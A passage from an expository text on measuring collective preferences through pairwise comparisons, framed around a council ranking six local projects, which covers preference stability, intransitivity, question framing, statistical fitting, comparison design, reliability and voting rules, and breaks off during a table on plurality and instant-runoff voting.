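*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated questions many more times, asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, participants saw five facts about each patient, including how many years of life the patient would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in varying order.

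Three of the six pairs were easy, and participants chose their usual patient, meaning the one they picked more often, at least 99% of the time. The other three divided participants, who chose their usual patient between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with Clayton and colleagues' 77%, because someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure. The average and spread of the figures imply that any two answers to a hard pair would agree roughly 80% of the time, close to the result for profiles. The true rate for the public may be lower, because the analysis covers only the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

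Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the hard pairs, people were less consistent when the gap was small (the correlation was 0.43). People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not explain the inconsistency.

Clayton and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement hardly depended on which profiles people saw. The two findings may be compatible, because Clayton and colleagues averaged over people with different tastes, so a pair that was a close call for one person could be easy for another. Boerstler and colleagues measured closeness separately for each participant and picked their easy pairs so that nearly everyone would agree on them. If close calls cause most of the inconsistency, many of the reversed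 answers do little harm, because the person values the two options almost equally.

People may also change how they weigh the facts from one day to the next. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the predictions across that person's sessions. The predictions matched for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, the figure was 89%, so only about half of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of fitting a model to 60 choices. A council that wants to average out this kind of error should repeat its questions on different days.

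### Cycles in one person's choices

Some inconsistencies show up even if nobody answers the same question twice. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. A cycle, like the earlier one between the playground, the garden and the trees, violates transitivity.

A single cycle may be due to chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model with σ equal to 1, a resident with Anna and Ben's values for these three projects (8, 7 and 6) would produce a cycle about 13% of the time, and a resident who answered at random would produce one 25% of the time.

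To allow for accidental errors, psychologists ask each question many times and check a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a person picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also pick x over z at least half the time. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models always meet this condition because they give each option a single latent value. A real violation would mean no such set of values can describe the person's choices.

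Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. Between a and e, the difference in chances would be too large to ignore, so the same people would choose e. They would be following a rule Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder, in which people decide by the more important feature unless the options differ too little on it to matter, in which case they decide by the other feature.

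Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and selected the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weeks, each chose between the two options in every pair 20 times. The first student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student described using almost exactly the predicted rule, but didn't think it could lead to intransitive choices, though the student wasn't sure.

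The pattern was less common when the gambles were further apart. Tversky gave 36 other students several sets of gambles. Thirteen students showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when neighbouring gambles differed twice as much in the chance of winning.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having intransitive preferences. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever place is nearest to that day's classroom. On Mondays the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Overall, the professor picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop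 over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Each day's preferences are perfectly transitive, and the cycle comes from adding them up. (Majority votes can produce cycles in groups in the same way.)

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition. If a person's preferences vary but are transitive at every moment, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

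The professor meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's first student breaks it, having picked a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices for each pair, excesses like this could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight students broke the condition somewhere, but only one did so by a clearly significant amount.

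Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of results broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same student. The researchers concluded that there is little evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, dispute this. A test can fail to reject transitivity without providing evidence for it. When they compared the competing explanations directly, the choices of Tversky's first student were ten times as likely under a model with no restrictions as under varying but transitive preferences. The same kind of comparison gave strong evidence against transitivity for about a quarter of participants in four later replications, including the one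 by Regenwetter and colleagues. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test Regenwetter and colleagues used also assumes that a person draws a preference at random for each choice. That assumption would not hold for someone whose preferences depend on a mood that lasts the whole session.

The evidence suggests that most people's choices fit transitive preferences that vary, but a minority probably use rules like the one Tversky described. These gambles were a severe test of transitivity because Tversky designed them to produce cycles.

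Cycles are not very common with more ordinary questions. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (2022), Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues asked 247 students to compare reasons for attending classes, such as interest in learning, fear of trouble with the university, and habit. Only 8% of the sets of three comparisons were intransitive. When the students compared themselves, their mothers and their best friends by age, height and weight, the figure was 2.6%, so some of the 8% must be slips.

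About 32% of the students produced at least one cycle. Another 46% had no cycles but judged some reasons equally important, and 11% ordered the three kinds of reason differently depending on how the statements were worded. Only 11% gave the same strict order throughout. Students who misunderstood which kind of reason a statement expressed were more likely to produce cycles or ties, so clearer wording might prevent some of them. Students answered each question only once, so we can't tell how many cycles would have recurred if they had answered again.

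### How the question can change the answer

The most serious systematic errors arise when the way a council asks a question changes which feature people pay attention to. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Some students saw one dictionary and said what they would pay for it, while others saw two and priced both. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

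| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The $4 difference between students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two columns was too large to be chance. Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover. People who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, so the cover matters less to them.

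Hsee then used this idea to predict a reversal. Another 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had an average grade of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the language the job required. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students said they understood what the grades meant much better than what the number of programs meant. As predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate was the one with better grades, while those who saw both offered slightly more to the experienced one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many reversals of this kind and found that the same explanation fitted them.

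All of these students gave prices, whether they saw one option or two. The reversal therefore comes from seeing options together, not from choosing between them, so it can also appear when residents score all six projects on one page.

When people see options together, they give more weight to features that are easy to compare, whether or not those features are important. Suppose one leaflet promises 40 trees and another 30, and each describes how much shade the trees will give. Residents can compare the numbers more easily than the descriptions. Tversky's gambles produced inconsistent choices partly because the students could compare the printed prizes more precisely than the slices of a disc that showed the chances of winning.

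People's preferences can also depend on the type of answer a question asks for. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein report three experiments in which people chose between a bet with a better chance of winning and one with a larger prize, and later put a price on each. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. Slovic and Lichtenstein suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win. Psychologists have since proposed a more general principle, called compatibility, that a feature counts for more when it is measured on the same scale as the answer. If the council asked residents how much they would pay for each project, it might therefore give an advantage to projects whose benefits it describes in money, such as lower heating bills for the library.

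People may also favour the option on one side of the screen. We can model this by adding a bonus, b, to the latent value of whichever option is on the left. Suppose the playground is worth 0.2 more than the garden, b is 0.4, and σ is 1. Without the bonus, residents would pick the playground 55% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If the garden is always on the left, they pick the playground only 45% of the time, so the playground loses. If the council chooses the sides at random, the figure returns to almost exactly 55%.

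Clayton and colleagues found little sign of such a bias. If people had often clicked on the same side regardless of the profiles, they should have given the same answer more often when the repeated question kept the profiles in place. Instead, they did so slightly less often in two of the three surveys that tested this. The questions contained long lists of features, though, so the result may not hold for a quick choice between two pictures. Randomising the sides has no downside. Repeating a pair with the sides reversed also identifies anyone who always clicks on the left, because they will contradict themselves every time.

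### Whether people judge better with one option or two

In some cases, seeing options together clearly leads to better judgements. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which is at least as useful because the owner can throw the broken pieces away. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who see only one package of baseball cards tend to value ten good cards more than the same ten with three worse ones added.

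In other cases, it is harder to tell which judgement to trust. In an experiment in Hsee's 1996 paper, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they saw one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. Someone who cares mainly about money should trust the first judgement, but someone who would resent the neighbour's larger share for years might be better off with the second. Sunstein's collection also includes a comparison between a politician who would create 5,000 jobs but has a criminal conviction and one who would create 1,000 jobs and has no conviction. The first tends to do better when people see both together. Voters may be right to give the extra jobs more weight, or the contrast between the numbers may distract them from a conviction they would care about if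 they saw that candidate alone.

So neither way of asking is always closer to what people care about. A comparison helps when an important feature is hard to judge by itself, such as the number of entries in a dictionary, but it can mislead when it draws attention to a difference that will hardly matter after the choice. For example, residents will live with the project the council builds and will rarely think about how it compares with the rejected plans.

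The council can reduce the conflict by explaining what its numbers mean. If it tells residents in a leaflet that a typical local street has 20 trees, someone who sees only the tree project can tell that 40 is a lot. If Hsee's explanation is right, separate and joint judgements should then move closer together. The council could also show some residents one project each and others all six. If the two groups put a pair of projects in different orders, it should find out which feature caused the difference and ask residents how much that feature would matter to them once the project was built.

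## How many comparisons are needed, and which pairs to ask

A single answer shows only which of two projects one resident picked on one occasion. To place all six projects on a scale, the council has to combine answers about different pairs. The scale's precision depends on how many answers the council collects and which pairs it asks about.

### Fitting latent values to the answers

Researchers usually fit latent values by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the collected answers most probable. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example in which people compare three options, judging each pair 30 times. If the options are three of the council's projects, the trees beat the bus shelters 27 to 3, the playground beats the trees 23 to 7, and the playground beats the shelters 30 to 0.

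Estimating each gap separately gives inconsistent answers here. Under the Bradley–Terry model with σ equal to 1, the gap between two options is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. That puts the trees 2.20 above the shelters and the playground 1.19 above the trees, so the playground should be 3.39 above the shelters. But the playground beat the shelters 30 to 0, which implies an infinite gap.

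Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. For any trial set of values, the model gives the probability of each answer, and the likelihood is the product of all 90 probabilities. If the shelters are fixed at 0, the likelihood is highest with the trees at 2.47 and the playground at 3.79. The answers are about 300 times as probable under these values as under values of 0, 1 and 2.

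| Pair | Actual wins out of 30 | Wins predicted by the fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Trees over shelters | 27 | 27.7 |
| Playground over trees | 23 | 23.7 |
| Playground over shelters | 30 | 29.3 |

The model's predictions match each project's total wins, though not the exact result for any pair. The playground won 53 comparisons, and the model predicts 53 (23.7 + 29.3). The usual algorithm, which Jones and Davies describe, uses these totals to find the values. It starts from rough values based on wins and losses, raises the value of any option that won more often than predicted, lowers the value of any that won less often, and repeats until the values stop changing.

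The method still fails if one option wins every comparison, because any finite value for that option would be too low. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated experiments with known values and found that unanimous pairs made the fitted gaps too large on average, while discarding those pairs made the gaps too small. They recommend adding a mild assumption that gaps are moderate. This assumption matters most when there are few answers.

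Each fitted value has a standard error, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the true value. Jones and Davies calculate it as

standard error = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all the option's comparisons)

where p is the predicted probability that the option wins. In the example, the standard error is 0.37 for the trees and 0.60 for the shelters, though each appeared in 60 comparisons. The shelters nearly always lost, and a predictable result adds little information. For a resident with Anna and Ben's values, p(1 − p) is 0.20 when the playground meets the garden and 0.0025 when it meets the shelters. An answer about the close pair is therefore about 80 times as informative.

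### Which pairs to ask

A comparison graph is a network whose points are the options and whose links are the pairs people were asked about. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of links joins every option to every other. Suppose residents compare the playground, garden and trees with each other, and the library, bicycle lane and shelters with each other, but never compare projects from different groups. Adding ten to the values of the first three projects would leave every predicted answer unchanged, so the council couldn't tell which group was better.

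A connected graph can still be a poor choice of pairs. The next table compares four ways to divide 90 answers evenly among pairs. It assumes that the projects are close enough in value for all answers to be about equally informative. The last two columns give each figure as a multiple of its value when all 15 pairs are asked.

| Design | Pairs asked | Answers per pair | Variance of the least certain gap | Total squared error |
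|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 15 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of three projects against each of the other three | 9 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Star: one project against each of the others | 5 | 18 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Chain: each project against the next in a line | 5 | 18 | 5 | 2.33 |

Asking every pair works well because indirect comparisons also help estimate each gap. Residents compare the playground and the garden directly only six times, but they also compare each with the trees six times, and those 12 answers are as informative about the gap as three direct ones. There are four such indirect routes, one through each of the other projects, so the gap is estimated as precisely as if residents had compared the two directly 18 times. In the chain, residents compare each pair of neighbouring projects 18 times, so those gaps are estimated just as precisely. But the gap between the two ends is the sum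 of five estimated gaps, so its variance is five times as large.

The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of options. By the same calculation, with 60 options a chain's total squared error would be about 20 times that of asking every pair, while a star's would be only about twice as large. Shah and colleagues proved a general result about the worst-case total squared error of the best available estimation method, given d options and n answers. The error grows as d²/n when every pair is asked or the pairs form a star, but at least as fast as d³/n for a chain or for two fully compared groups joined by a single link. To keep the same total error when the number of options doubles, a good design therefore needs four times as many answers, and a chain needs at least eight times as many.

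A good design can also leave out most pairs. Shah and colleagues found that the error still scales as d²/n when each option appears in only a few pairs, as long as the pairs form an expander, a graph in which no large group of options is connected to the rest by only a few pairs. With many options, this is more practical than the complete graph, which needs at least one answer for every pair.

Shah and colleagues tested these predictions on Mechanical Turk with 140 people in each of three tasks: judging ages, distances and the areas of circles. They randomly assigned each person to one of five graphs and estimated the values from the answers of five people at a time. The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest.

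Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, however, recommend comparing only neighbours in some experiments. They simulated five images whose order was known in advance, spaced so that 75% of people would prefer each image to the next. For the same number of answers, asking about only the four neighbouring pairs gave estimates that were similarly accurate to those from all ten pairs, and more stable. The distant pairs were nearly useless here because their results were so predictable, with the best image beating the worst 99.7% of the time. This design requires knowing the order beforehand, as a researcher does when compressing a photograph by increasing amounts. A council usually can't use it, because it asks people to compare projects in order to find out how they rank.

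### Comparisons or scores for the same number of answers

Instead of 90 comparisons, the council could ask for 90 scores, 15 for each project. If n scores are split evenly over d projects and each has an independent error with standard deviation s, a project's average score has a variance of s²d/n. The total squared error over all d projects is then s²d²/n, which scales with d and n as it does for a good set of comparisons. Shah and colleagues concluded that the choice between formats depends on the noise in a single answer and the range of the latent values, and hardly at all on the number of options or answers. A council could therefore measure the noise in a small trial and apply the result to a larger survey.

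Their proof doesn't settle which format is better for a range of noise levels, but we can work out the boundary for six nearly equal projects. A choice records only which of two impressions was stronger, not by how much, so it gives about 64% (2/π) as much information as a measurement of the difference itself. With that adjustment, comparisons estimate the gaps between projects more precisely if σ, the noise in a comparison, is less than about 1.24 times the noise in a score. For a very long list, this threshold falls to 1.13.

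The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each impression has an error of 1 and scores given on different occasions may also drift by 1.

| | Standard error of a gap, 15 scores per project | Standard error of a gap, 6 answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Drift of 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Without drift, a comparison has 1.41 times the noise of a score, and scores are more precise. Drift makes the two formats equally noisy, and comparisons then become more precise. If a comparison took half as long as a score, the council could collect 180 comparisons in the same time, and they would be more precise in both rows. Comparisons lose precision relative to scores when projects are far apart, because the answers become predictable.

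The earlier results for groups of five on Mechanical Turk roughly fit this rule. Scores were competitive with comparisons on spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, but not on piano notes, where the rates differed most.

### How many answers the council needs

The number of answers needed depends on how small a difference the council wants to detect. If it asks every pair equally often and the projects are close in value, the standard error of the estimated gap between any two is about √(4(d − 1)/n) on the Bradley–Terry scale. A common rule is to trust a gap that is at least twice its standard error. The last column shows the smallest such gap as the share of direct choices between the two projects that the better one would win.

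| Answers about six projects | Standard error of a gap | Smallest clear majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.47 | 72% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 1,500 | 0.12 | 56% |

So 90 answers are enough to distinguish the playground from the shelters, but probably not from the garden. If 300 residents each answered five questions, the council would have 1,500 answers and could detect much smaller differences. These figures assume that answers are independent, but several answers from one resident reflect the same tastes, so a council that wants to represent the neighbourhood should ask many people a few questions each.

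Examiners and education researchers use simpler rules, but they count comparisons in two ways. One is to divide the number of answers by the number of projects, so 90 answers about six projects make 15 per project. The other is to count the comparisons each project appears in, which averages 30 because each answer involves two projects.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments of people's work. It found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Each comparison counts towards both pieces in the pair, so for six projects these figures correspond to 30 to 42 answers in total for 0.70, and 78 to 111 for 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded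 that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. The council's 90 answers exceed that, at 15 per project, or 30 if each answer is counted for both projects in the pair.

Such rules save a lot of work on long lists. A set of 100 essays has 4,950 possible pairs, but a rule of ten comparisons per essay requires only 1,000.

### What the reliability figures measure

The reliability in Verhavert and colleagues' guideline is scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in the fitted values that is not due to estimation error:

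scale separation reliability = (variance of fitted values − average squared standard error) / variance of fitted values

In the three-project example, the fitted values of 0, 2.47 and 3.79 have a variance of 2.47, and the average squared standard error is 0.22. The reliability is therefore (2.47 − 0.22) / 2.47, or 0.91.

A rule based on essays may not suit a council, because the formula gives lower reliability when the items are more alike. Jones and Davies report that the fitted values in such studies typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the fitted values of six good projects had a standard deviation of only 0.5, 90 answers would give a reliability of about 0.47, even if residents answered as carefully as the examiners.

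Split-half reliability is the correlation between scales from two randomly chosen groups of judges. It is easier to interpret because it shows whether other judges would produce the same scale. However, each group supplies only half the answers, so the correlation underestimates the reliability of the full scale. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, turns a split-half correlation r into 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.70 to 0.82. Kinnear and colleagues point out that the formula was derived for tests made up of separate items, so it may not be exact for comparisons.

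The two measures can disagree. Jones and Davies have occasionally found scale separation reliability above 0.7 and split-half reliability below it. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that scale separation reliability can stand in for agreement between judges, but only if researchers raise the usual threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Even then, one very consistent resident answering all 90 questions could produce a high value, and the council would have learned nothing about anyone else.

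### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Close pairs are more informative, so choosing pairs at random seems wasteful. Adaptive comparative judgement, which Pollitt developed for examinations, uses the answers so far to pair items that appear similar in quality. But items may appear similar, or different, only by chance.

Suppose 100 essays are equally good and judges compare them in 50 random pairs, so that chance decides the 50 winners and 50 losers. If judges then compare winners only with winners, and losers only with losers, the only answers linking the two groups will be those from the first round, all of which favoured the winners. The model will therefore put an infinite gap between two equally good groups. If the judges instead continue with nine more rounds of random pairs, about half of the new answers will link the groups, and the first-round winners will win only about half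 of those. Their share of all the answers between the groups will fall to about 59%, which implies a gap of about 0.4.

Real adaptive systems are less extreme, but they also collect few answers that could correct an early result that arose by chance. The fitted values spread out too far, and scale separation reliability counts the extra spread as real differences between items. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliabilities above 0.8.

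Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with the 150 English essays that Benton and Gallacher also used. One set of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive scale had a reported reliability of 0.97. Vitello and Bramley then had examiners compare some of the essays in every possible pair to measure how far the scale had stretched. Correcting for this lowered the reliability to 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the random pairs (0.84 and 0.72 in the final analysis). But the scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for another one, so the higher reliability did not bring greater validity.

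According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these findings led the company Digital Assess to make its system less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive system of its own. Jones and Davies advise researchers to pair items at random.

Adaptive pairing can still save effort, provided that researchers judge it by something other than its own reliability figure. In *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023) used image and video experiments in which viewers had already judged every pair, along with one simulated dataset. They let various algorithms choose pairs one after another, drew a recorded answer for each, and compared the resulting scale with the one based on all the pairs. With a tenth of the answers that 15 viewers would give by each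 judging every pair, the better adaptive methods reached correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 and did better than random choice. The order and relative spacing were good, but the size of the gaps could still have been wrong, because doubling every value on a scale leaves the correlation unchanged.

With six projects the council has only 15 pairs to choose from, so it would gain little from an adaptive system. It can ask about every pair equally often, in random order, and randomise which side each project appears on.

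### Best–worst questions

In a best–worst question, people see several options and pick the best and the worst. With four options, their answer gives the order of five of the six pairs. If a resident picks the playground as best and the shelters as worst, the playground beats the other three, and the trees and the library both beat the shelters. Only the order of the trees and the library remains unknown. In general, a question with m options gives the order of 2m − 3 pairs. The share of pairs covered falls as options are added, to seven of 10 with five options and nine of 15 with six.

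*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* compared this format with ratings from 1 to 9. In one study, 332 people judged how distinctive 30 faces were, in two sessions at least three days apart. Half rated each face once per session. The other half answered 30 best–worst questions with five faces in each. A face's score was the number of times a person picked it as most distinctive minus the number of times they picked it as least distinctive. The average correlation between a person's two sessions was 0.66 for best–worst questions and 0.53 for ratings. In another study, about 200 people judged the trustworthiness of 31 faces, and the corresponding correlations were 0.76 and 0.63. The best–worst questions in that study used 31 sets of six faces, arranged so that each pair of faces appeared together exactly once.

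The improvement is clear, but the best–worst groups saw each face five or six times and the others only once. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that rating every face twice and averaging the scores would have raised 0.53 to 0.69 and 0.63 to 0.77, slightly above the best–worst results. This assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, so the predicted gains may be too high if people remember their first rating. Both kinds of session took about seven minutes, so the studies still support best–worst questions as a better use of the same time.

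The reliability of group averages differed less between the two methods. With eight people judging distinctiveness, it was 0.70 for best–worst questions and 0.66 for ratings. With 50 people, the figures were 0.95 and 0.93.

Longer lists need more answers even when each question offers a larger set of options. Shah and colleagues showed that when people pick the best of a fixed number of options, the total squared error still scales as d²/n, where d is the number of items on the list and n is the number of answers. Larger sets can only reduce the error by a constant factor, and people make noisier choices as the set grows. For the council's list, sets of three or four would be a reasonable compromise between a pairwise question and a full ranking.

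### Whether to allow "not sure"

Researchers have disagreed for more than a century about whether to let people decline to choose. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception, accepted undecided answers in the nineteenth century and counted each as half a choice for each option. Later researchers mostly required people to guess.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against allowing ties. They simulated viewers who declined to choose whenever the difference they perceived was too small, and split those votes equally between the two items. The estimates varied less between simulated experiments, but the estimated differences between items were always too small. Even when viewers decline to choose, they often lean slightly in the right direction, and splitting the vote discards that information. Researchers could correct for this by modelling how people use the tie option, but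 they would need extra data, such as answers about pairs of identical items.

Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) made the opposite recommendation in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, based on an experiment with real people. They showed each pair of images for five seconds and asked which image contained more dots. One image always had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340. Each person answered 40 questions with a "not sure" button and 40 without, and the analysis covered 235 people. They also divided the "not sure" answers equally between the two images.

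With the button, the share of correct answers followed the number of dots more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.83 without it), and the standard curve for such data fitted better. People reported slightly less mental demand (a median of 75 out of 100 instead of 77.5), but their overall workload score was the same.

The button didn't make answers more accurate, though. People chose correctly 71.7% of the time when they had to choose. With the button, they were undecided 10% of the time, and the figure was 70.3% after those answers were divided. The difference suggests that they would have guessed right more than half the time when they were undecided. In the fitted curves, people also seemed to need more extra dots to be right 75% of the time with the button (27.1) than without it (25.2).

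The experiment and the simulation therefore agree more in their results than in their recommendations. In both, the third option made results more regular and differences look smaller. A council that mainly wants the order of its projects can offer this option, while one that wants to estimate the gaps between them should require a choice or model the undecided answers. Any council that offers a third option should separate "I like them equally" from "I don't know enough to say", because the first is an opinion about the projects, while the second may mean that the resident needs a better description of them.

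## Turning pairwise answers into a group decision

Fitted latent values put the projects on a scale, but a council can also treat each answer as a vote and apply a voting rule. The rule matters because the same residents can produce different winners under different rules. Suppose 100 residents rank four of the six projects like this:

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
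| 40 | Playground | Trees | Garden | Library |
| 35 | Garden | Trees | Library | Playground |
| 25 | Library | Garden | Trees | Playground |

### Majority margins and cycles

The majority margin between two projects is the number of residents who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The garden beats the trees 60 to 40, so its margin is +20.

| | Against garden | Against trees | Against playground | Against library |
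|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | – | +20 | +20 | +50 |
| Trees | −20 | – | +20 | +50 |
| Playground | −20 | −20 | – | −20 |
| Library | −50 | −50 | +20 | – |

The garden has a positive margin against every other project, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The playground has the most first choices (40, compared with 35 for the garden), but it loses to each of the others because the remaining 60 residents put it last.

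Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, even if every resident is perfectly consistent. Imagine a committee of three:

- A parent ranks the playground first, the garden second and the bicycle lane third.
- A gardener ranks the garden first, the bicycle lane second and the playground third.
- A cyclist ranks the bicycle lane first, the playground second and the garden third.

The playground beats the garden 2 to 1, the garden beats the bicycle lane 2 to 1, and the bicycle lane beats the playground 2 to 1. If the committee votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result.

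Voting theorists have proposed many rules for such cases. Copeland's rule picks the project that beats the most other projects in majority votes, and the minimax rule picks the one whose worst defeat is smallest. Both choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the committee's cycle, both give a three-way tie.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in practice. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) analysed an experiment in which 308 people in Finland ranked ideas for reforming the law on off-road traffic. Of the 41 topics, 38 had a Condorcet winner. Topics had between two and 15 ideas each, however, and those with only two can't produce a cycle.

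### Borda scores from random pairs

A project's Borda score is the number of projects ranked below it, summed over all residents. It also equals the project's total number of pairwise wins:

sum over residents of (projects ranked below i) = sum over other projects j of (residents who prefer i to j)

Both sides count every case in which one resident prefers project i to one other project. The left side groups these cases by resident and the right side groups them by opponent, so the totals are equal.

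In the first table, 35 residents rank the garden first, 25 rank it second and 40 rank it third, so its Borda score is 35 × 3 + 25 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 195. Its pairwise wins also add up to 195, with 60 against the trees, 60 against the playground and 75 against the library.

The council can therefore estimate Borda scores without asking anyone for a ranking, by repeatedly picking a resident at random and asking them about a random pair. The garden should win about 65% (195/300) of the comparisons it appears in, the trees 58%, the playground 40% and the library 37%.

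Lee and colleagues proved that this method needs few answers if an approximate result is good enough. The total grows slightly faster than the number of ideas, so each person's share stays small in a large crowd. Extrapolating from the Finnish data, they calculated that 1,000 people judging 100 ideas would need to answer about 19 questions each for a 5% error, or eight each for 10%. A 5% error means that the result could have come from the true comparisons with at most 5% of those involving each idea changed. The data came from lists of 15 or fewer, so these figures are optimistic if longer lists behave differently. They also found that having people rank small groups of ideas could cut the time per comparison by up to two-thirds.

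The estimate is biased if some projects face weaker opponents than others. Suppose the council collects 2,000 answers, but 800 compare the trees with the library, another 800 compare the garden with the playground, and each of the other four pairs gets 100. The trees win 70% of their comparisons and the garden only 61.5%, because the trees mostly faced the library, which they beat easily. The council can correct this by calculating the win rate for each pair and then averaging each project's rates with equal weight, which restores 58% for the trees and 65% for the garden. Adaptive pairing needs this correction because it pairs strong projects with each other. The council also has to choose at random which residents answer each question. If only parents answer questions about the playground, its score will be too high whichever opponents it faces.

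When pairs are sampled evenly, ranking items by their number of wins can match more elaborate methods. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested this on the Mechanical Turk comparisons of city distances, piano notes and spelling mistakes. Counting wins consistently did better than Spectral MLE, an algorithm that fits latent values to the answers.

A Borda winner need not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose 51 residents rank the playground first, the garden second and the library third, while 49 rank the garden first, the library second and the playground third. The playground wins both of its majority votes by 51 to 49, but the garden wins the Borda count by 149 to 102. More accurate answers would not resolve this disagreement, because a Condorcet winner needs only a bare majority against each alternative, while second-place rankings also add to an option's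 Borda score.

### Rules that pairwise totals can't compute

Plurality picks the project with the most first choices. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each resident's next choice. Pairwise totals aren't enough for either rule, as two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 residents show:

| Ranking | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
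|---|---|---|
| Playground, garden, trees | 50 | 20 |
| Garden, playground, trees | 20 | 50 |
| Trees, garden, playground | 30 | 0 |
| Trees, playground, garden | 0 | 30 |

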